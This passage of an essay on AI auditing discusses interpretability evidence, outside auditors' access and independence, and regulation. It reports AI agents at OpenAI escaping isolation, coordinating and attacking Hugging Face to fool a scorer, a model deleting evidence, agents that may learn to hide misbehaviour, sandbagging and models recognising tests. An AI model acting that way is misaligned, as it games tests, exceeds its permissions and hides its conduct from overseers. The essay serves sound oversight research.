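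In the Mythos case, anyone with a record of the model's actions could see that it had removed the evidence. The reading of its internals added a motive, which matters because a model might also delete files to tidy up. In the Opus case, the reading was the only sign, so that case is the better example of internals revealing what behaviour did not, but it is also harder to confirm.

Karvonen and colleagues say that Anthropic's safety reports (system cards) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 use interpretability on similar questions, such as whether a model recognised a test without saying so. Nobody knows the right answers, and the reports give caveats about how far to trust most of the examples. Both papers come from people who work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme. They mention no outside check of the readings and no release that Anthropic changed because of a reading.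 These cases are good reasons to investigate further, but weak evidence that the tools are accurate.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether readings suggest explanations that researchers would not have thought of, using four examples from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian, and researchers used the reading to trace this to faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models, whose training data could not have included the paper, and asked for five possible causes. For every example, the correct cause was among the first three suggestions in at least 60% of attempts.

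So when someone has already noticed a strange behaviour, a reading may suggest little that a good guesser would not. But nobody would have asked for explanations of the Opus model's reasoning about a grader, because there was nothing odd to see. Karvonen and colleagues did not test using the tools to scan large numbers of conversations for unusual readings, which would not require someone to notice a strange behaviour first.

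### Written reasoning as evidence

An auditor would normally read a model's written reasoning before interpreting its activations. The reasoning can contain an open admission, but it can also omit what matters, as in the Opus case. Karvonen and colleagues ran their search on models that reason in writing and found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even after reading the reasoning, and some whose cause the reasoning misrepresented. Activation readings did not improve predictions for the reasoning model they tested either.

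The models in the sandbagging game did not need to plan their underperformance in writing, because the red team had trained it into them directly. Taylor and colleagues think a model that devised such a strategy itself might be easier to catch, because its reasoning could reveal the plan, or harder to catch, if it adapted to the investigation. Suspicious passages in the written reasoning therefore deserve attention, but their absence is only weak evidence that a model is not sandbagging.

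### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted behaviours are probably easier to find in activations than natural ones. Training a model on a narrow set of examples leaves traces that are unrelated to the current conversation. For example, when researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, an investigator can often find the word by looking for concepts that are active at the start of a reply but absent from the prompt. Gemma's mistake about randomNum is caused by the word "max", which is in the prompt, so there is no such concept to find.

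This difference may explain why the same tools succeed in one kind of experiment and fail in another. According to the abstract of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paper, AI investigators with natural-language autoencoders were better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model than those without them. AuditBench suggests that this advantage depends on how researchers planted the behaviour in the model.

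Planted behaviours are harder to find than natural faults in one respect, because researchers train the models not to reveal them. Testing a model's behaviour is often enough to find a natural fault. If the shop owner's model has picked up a bad habit from old tutorials, for example, nothing has taught it to conceal the habit, and a specialist can find it by testing a sample of its payment pages. The case for reading internals is strongest for faults that are both natural and concealed, but none of these experiments contains a confirmed example.

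A better test could use faults that were discovered only after a model's release. Investigators who did not know about a fault would receive the model as it was before the discovery. All of them would have the best black-box tools and the same time and computing budget, but only some would also be able to read and change the model's internals. Repaired versions of the models could serve as harmless comparisons. AI systems could act as investigators if their training had ended before anyone reported the faults.

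If auditors with only black-box tools found 40 of 100 such faults, and auditors who could also read internals found 55 without more false alarms, this would show that reading internals finds faults that tests of behaviour miss. If the two groups did equally well, developers would have little reason to spend auditors' limited time on activations rather than on more tests of behaviour. Neither result would cover faults hidden so well that nobody has found them, because the test could not include them.

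## Can outside auditors protect people who cannot check for themselves?

The shop owner will never fit a probe or search a training dataset. For inspection to protect her, someone else has to do it, with more access than the developer gives the public. An outside auditor, a person or body that the developer does not employ, could have both the skill and the access.

Developers have good reasons to keep some material secret, such as customers' private conversations and security details that attackers could use. An auditor can study this material under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions. METR (2026), a US non-profit that tests advanced AI models, assigns non-public information to one of six confidentiality levels, and the strictest limits access even within METR.

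Deep access also matters because models can recognise tests. Apollo Research (2026), another testing organisation, argues that a deceptive model could look harmless whenever it notices it is being evaluated, and that outside evaluators need white-box access to counter this. The tools for using that access are still unreliable, but auditors need the access to try them. Developers accept part of the case for auditors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says outside assessments protect against blind spots.

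Auditors have already found problems that the public could not have found. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems each company uses to monitor its own AI agents. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. In May, METR published a review of Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a survey it relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk.

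### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors who can only send questions and read answers will miss too much. It distinguished four kinds of access, which the table applies to the leaking payment page.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What she could do about the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Request many payment pages and attack them |
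| Grey-box | Some of the model's inner signals, such as the probability of each word | See how close the model came to writing a leak on pages that turned out safe |
| White-box | Weights and all activations | Retrain the model, or switch features off and see whether the leak disappears |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results and other records | Find where the habit came from, and whether the company already knew |

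In *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR asks for a combination of these. "Loss of control" means that AI agents act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot stop them. METR proposes to study a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the development of more capable AI. According to Mother Jones, METR said in October 2026 that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

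METR also wants to know whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse behaviour. For example, a developer might notice that an agent deletes records of its mistakes, and penalise it for this until it sees no more deletions. The agent may have stopped deleting records, or it may have learned to delete them only when nobody would notice. An auditor who sees only the finished model would have trouble telling which. With copies saved during training and a record of what the developer penalised, she could look for when the behaviour changed and test the copies from before and after.

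After an incident, METR would examine transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide). The Decoder adds that METR would like to see experiments that remove part of the training data to learn how it influenced the model.

### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, investigate. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

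Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the automated scorer worked so that the agents could fool it.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The agreement left out whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose during training, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were adequate. The investigators could explain what the agents did and how they reasoned, but a user who wanted to know whether the incident could recur would have needed answers to the excluded questions.

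The investigators were to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited the team back twice, for six days in all, because the earlier data had gaps. During the first two visits the team had about 285 agent transcripts. Because OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of intrusion, the team could not tell from them how many agents saw the message board and declined to join the attack. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for agents that used the board. The team substantially expanded and revised its report after each return visit.

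They also tested whether the data was complete by drawing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers but could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not use either.

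### Auditors who could not read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. If 1,300 transcripts averaged two million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years to read them. Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

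The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but often had to accept the agents' word. Some errors went unnoticed for a while, and the agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators did not notice it lying about the evidence, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

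So the people checking AI on the public's behalf had a version of the shop owner's problem. They handled it better than she can, because they knew what could go wrong and told their readers. They could also check samples, although this has the same limits as testing a sample of payment pages. Even if 100 randomly chosen statements contain no errors, an analysis with 10,000 statements could still contain almost 300 errors. Checking statements also does not reveal what the analysis left out, and Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' reports were often missing key details.

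A second model could read the same transcripts, and people could focus on the points where the two models disagreed. The second model would need to come from another developer, since two copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. OpenAI might refuse to send its secrets to a competitor's servers, but an auditor could run an open-weight model on OpenAI's own premises. Open weights could help users in this way even if nobody inspects them.

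Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, takes the case as evidence that people cannot rely on AI to protect them from AI. Wijk and colleagues are less pessimistic, saying that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help, which leaves a choice between a flawed analysis and hardly any analysis.

### The terms that developers offered in autumn 2026

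After the attack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar promise. Both companies have since agreed terms with several auditors, and the table shows how much those terms differ. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms that OpenAI and its auditors announced in November.

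| Auditor and developer | What the auditor examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; no customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Safety practices, with access like an employee's | Anthropic pays, and the companies already do business together |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run; narrower than METR's own proposal |
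| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Models' internals during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR's team at Anthropic has company hardware, office space and internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, organisations such as the biosecurity group SecureBio do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level receive more information and may publish without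 permission.

Critics said OpenAI's terms fell well short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, who objected that only two of the auditors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said conversations with staff matter because they show investigators what they have overlooked. An auditor who meets only people OpenAI has approved may never hear from an engineer who knows where else she should look.

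OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Auditors may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. The narrow scope also helps readers tell whether an auditor has addressed the claims it set out to test. Apollo, for instance, will test four specific claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers. But thezvi points out that none of the four auditors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

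Under Apollo's terms, if an employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. This rule keeps rumours out of reports, but it also lets OpenAI keep out an accurate statement that Apollo cannot prove. Apollo can tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell them what the statement was.

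### The dispute over three dismissals

OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise and say the new structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during the week he left. He asked colleagues why the negotiations were happening when Altman had already committed publicly, and said nobody had a good answer.

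OpenAI also has a case. Auditors can work with confidential material only if everyone involved respects the rules on sharing it, and METR imposes strict rules on its own staff. If the three researchers broke a reasonable rule, OpenAI could hardly ignore that while giving outsiders access to more of its systems.

Judging the dismissals would require knowing what the researchers shared, with whom, and what they had permission to share. thezvi does not claim to know whether the dismissals were justified, but worries that they will make other employees more cautious with auditors. That could happen even if OpenAI was entirely in the right, because employees who are unsure what they may share will probably say less. A written list of what staff may tell an auditor, with protection for anyone who follows it, would reduce this effect.

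### Who pays, and who may publish

METR does not accept payment from the companies it evaluates. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR also refuses donations from those companies' employees, and that it had raised $71 million in six months. It accepts free use of the companies' models, and OpenAI provided the credits for the Hugging Face investigation. Several of METR's staff used to work for the developers it examines, and some of its funders have ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement long concerned with the dangers of AI. Ties to former colleagues might make an auditor lenient, while worried donors might make it too ready to see danger.

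Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that evaluators inside a company should have no other significant business with it. Anthropic acknowledges that funding standards are unsettled and is discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money. Goodfire is a less obvious case. thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

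An audited company may also influence who audits it. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the audit teams.

Outside auditors gained more freedom to publish their findings during 2026. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published text. In August, OpenAI could remove non-public information from the Hugging Face report, but the investigators could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions. Since October, Anthropic has had no veto over METR's assessments. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

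Even these terms can leave readers with little to check. In its November report on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's conclusions are still informative, but an outside expert who doubts them cannot retrace the argument. A contributor to Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise should decide what to withhold, and that the public version should always record the reasons for redactions and any serious disagreement. This would at least take the decision away from the company that a finding might embarrass.

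### The comparison with credit ratings

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans into investments and paid rating agencies to judge how safe they were. A bank that disliked an agency's rating could hire a more lenient one. The agencies gave many risky bundles the highest grade. The policy analyst Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects AI auditors to become similarly lenient if developers can choose among them.

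Scholl is criticising a proposal by Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom. Under it, a government would set safety standards and license private organisations to test models against them. A licensed organisation that let unsafe models through could lose its licence. Developers who volunteered and whose models passed would gain partial protection from lawsuits. Freedman hopes the scheme will keep technical facts separate from political decisions.

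Penalties would have to be very large to outweigh pressure from clients. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer who would leave if it refused to certify a model. Being lenient would then be worth $5 million over ten years. Scholl mentions that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX were fined $745,000. If a bad certificate had a 20% chance of leading to a fine of that size, the expected cost would be $149,000. The fine would have to exceed $25 million for honesty to be the more profitable choice.

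Supporters of licensing can answer that losing a licence hurts an auditor more than a fine. Scholl replies that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms, because so few would remain. A related proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark would let the private regulators punish developers as well as refuse them certificates. Someone other than the developer could also assign the auditor at random, as reformers proposed for credit ratings. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition meant to make auditors improve their methods. That loss seems acceptable to me, since auditors who compete for developers' business are at least as likely to compete on speed and leniency as on better methods. They could still compete for a licence on how many faults they find.

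The comparison fits METR less well, because it charges no fee. But METR needs developers to give it access, and a developer could invite a friendlier organisation next time. Non-profits may also struggle to grow. METR's chief executive has said that it cannot hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*.

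Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks this comparison counts against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, while six people at an AI company will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

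### What the law adds

The agreements above are voluntary. In September, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed an accord at the White House that committed them to independent outside auditors. OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. As long as developers control what auditors can see, a developer could show them very little and still claim to have met the commitment.

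Two California bills introduced in 2025 take different approaches. SB 813, as introduced, resembled the licensing proposal. The state's attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could use a certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury or damaged property. If a similar defence covered stolen card numbers, certification might leave the shop owner's customers worse off. In market experiments by Dulleck and colleagues, holding the seller liable protected customers far better than letting them see what they had received. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency, and people could report misconduct to that agency. Enrolment makes auditors easier to hold to account, but does not by itself give them access to a model.

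Governments can also investigate developers directly. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. California is suing OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Investigators with legal powers can demand documents that a company would never volunteer to an auditor, but they usually get involved only after something has gone wrong.

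### What reaches the shop owner

All these auditors could do their work well and still not discover that her page leaks. METR examines whether AI agents could escape their developers' control, and Apollo examines whether models secretly subvert their developers. If her page leaks because the model copied a bad habit from old tutorials, the model has done neither. The audits could help her if the model deliberately sabotaged her code, since they look for that kind of hidden behaviour. Otherwise they protect her mainly as a member of the public, for instance if they stop rogue agents from attacking the company that hosts her website.

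The model she uses may also differ from the one the auditors examined. Tom's Guide reports OpenAI's finding that its agents tried to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less often in the ordinary ChatGPT set-up. A worrying result about an internal agent may therefore be weak evidence about her chatbot. Reassuring results can also go out of date. METR's May review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, although Anthropic had by then built a stronger one.

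Her page needs a more ordinary audit, in which security specialists regularly attack a sample of the pages her website tool produces. A body that licensed such tools based on their results could require these audits, and readings of the model's internals might help the specialists choose which pages to test.

Auditors would then have to tell each shop owner the rate for shops like hers. Suppose 30% of pages for shops that sell in two currencies leak, no other pages do, and such shops are 1% of customers. The overall rate is then 0.3%. Reporting only the 30% figure would frighten every owner, and reporting only the 0.3% figure would reassure the owners whose shops are in danger.

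### Turning internal evidence into something people can use

Evidence from inside a model can make a report look better supported than it is. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, had a small AI model write 600 audit reports about passages from AI laws and policies. Each report covered one of 60 cases and came with one of ten kinds of evidence. Some kinds contained quotations and notes on the passage, while others contained readings of another model's internals as it processed the passage, such as labelled sparse-autoencoder features. Reviewers scored some of the reports from 1 to 5, with lower scores being better for misuse of evidence.

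| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Claims tied to the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations and notes | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Readings of internals | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports with readings of internals cited about ten pieces of evidence each, compared with about four for reports based on quotations and notes. The extra citations did not make them more accurate. In another condition, Yoo secretly supplied readings from a different case. The reports cited these almost as often, and 39 of the 60 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. They were mostly right because the writing model could read the passage, but they cited evidence that had nothing to do with it. Only three of the 39 included a warning that the evidence was weak.

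The two kinds of evidence together scored highest for usefulness, but they also contained far more material than the quotations and notes alone. Yoo's reports interpreted written policies, so the results may not carry over to audits of a model's behaviour. A stronger writing model might also have detected the swap. Swapping in another model's readings would be a good routine test for auditors who use AI to draft their reports. If the draft reaches the same conclusion after the swap, the original readings did not support it.

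The shop owner should not have to interpret any of this. Kim and colleagues found that most people never clicked on the sources a chatbot offered, so a warning should begin with what she needs to do. An auditor could publish the full technical evidence for specialists and send her a warning like the invented example below.

| Part of the notice | What the shop owner reads |
|---|---|
| What to do | Take your payment page offline if version 4.2 wrote it and you sell in two currencies. Ask your website company to scan it. |
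| Why | We tested 200 pages like yours. Sixty saved card numbers in a file that anyone could open. |
| How to look yourself | Open this address on your own site. If it shows card numbers, the page leaks. If it shows nothing, you still need the scan. |
| What we did not test | Later versions, and pages that take subscriptions. |
| What the company withheld | Details of how it trained the model. They do not affect this advice. |

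The notice does not need to mention features or activations, even if examining the model's internals led the auditor to the problem, because tests have confirmed the leak. An auditor who finds only a suspicious feature and no leaking page should report it to the developer and other specialists, because it would worry the shop owner, who could not act on it.

### A record of whether audits reduce harm

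A regulator could test whether audits of ordinary website tools protect people by choosing at random which companies to audit first. It might audit 100 of 200 website companies this year and the rest next year. At the end of the first year, specialists who did not know which companies had been audited would attack pages from both groups. If the audited companies' pages leaked clearly less often, the audits probably caused the difference. Without random selection, a low leak rate among audited companies would not show that audits work, because careful companies may be more willing to invite auditors. A long list of audit findings would not show it either, since developers may ignore them. The study would need many companies as well as many pages, because one faulty tool can produce thousands of pages with the same leak.

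There are too few leading AI developers for such a comparison. Their auditors could instead measure how much they miss. Suppose two teams examine the same model separately. One finds 12 serious faults and the other finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's faults, so a reasonable guess is that it finds about half of all the faults there are, which makes the total

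12 × 10 / 6 = 20.

Together the teams found 16 different faults, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the teams work independently. If both used the same AI model to read the transcripts, they would tend to find and miss the same faults. If all 10 of the second team's faults were among the first team's 12, the formula would give a total of 12, implying that none remained. OpenAI's four auditors have different assignments, which covers more ground but makes this kind of estimate difficult.

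The estimate also fails for faults that no team could detect. Redwood Research argues that an assessment is reassuring only if it would have caught this particular model had it been misaligned, and suggests checking whether the model could fool the assessors. A developer could help by planting faults without telling the auditors, as in the auditing games, and publishing how many the auditors caught.

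For each fault auditors find, the public record should show when they reported it, when the developer fixed it, and whether a new test confirmed the fix. It should also list faults that were present during the audit but discovered only later. Users could then judge auditors by their results, the kind of evidence Goldman thought novices could use best.
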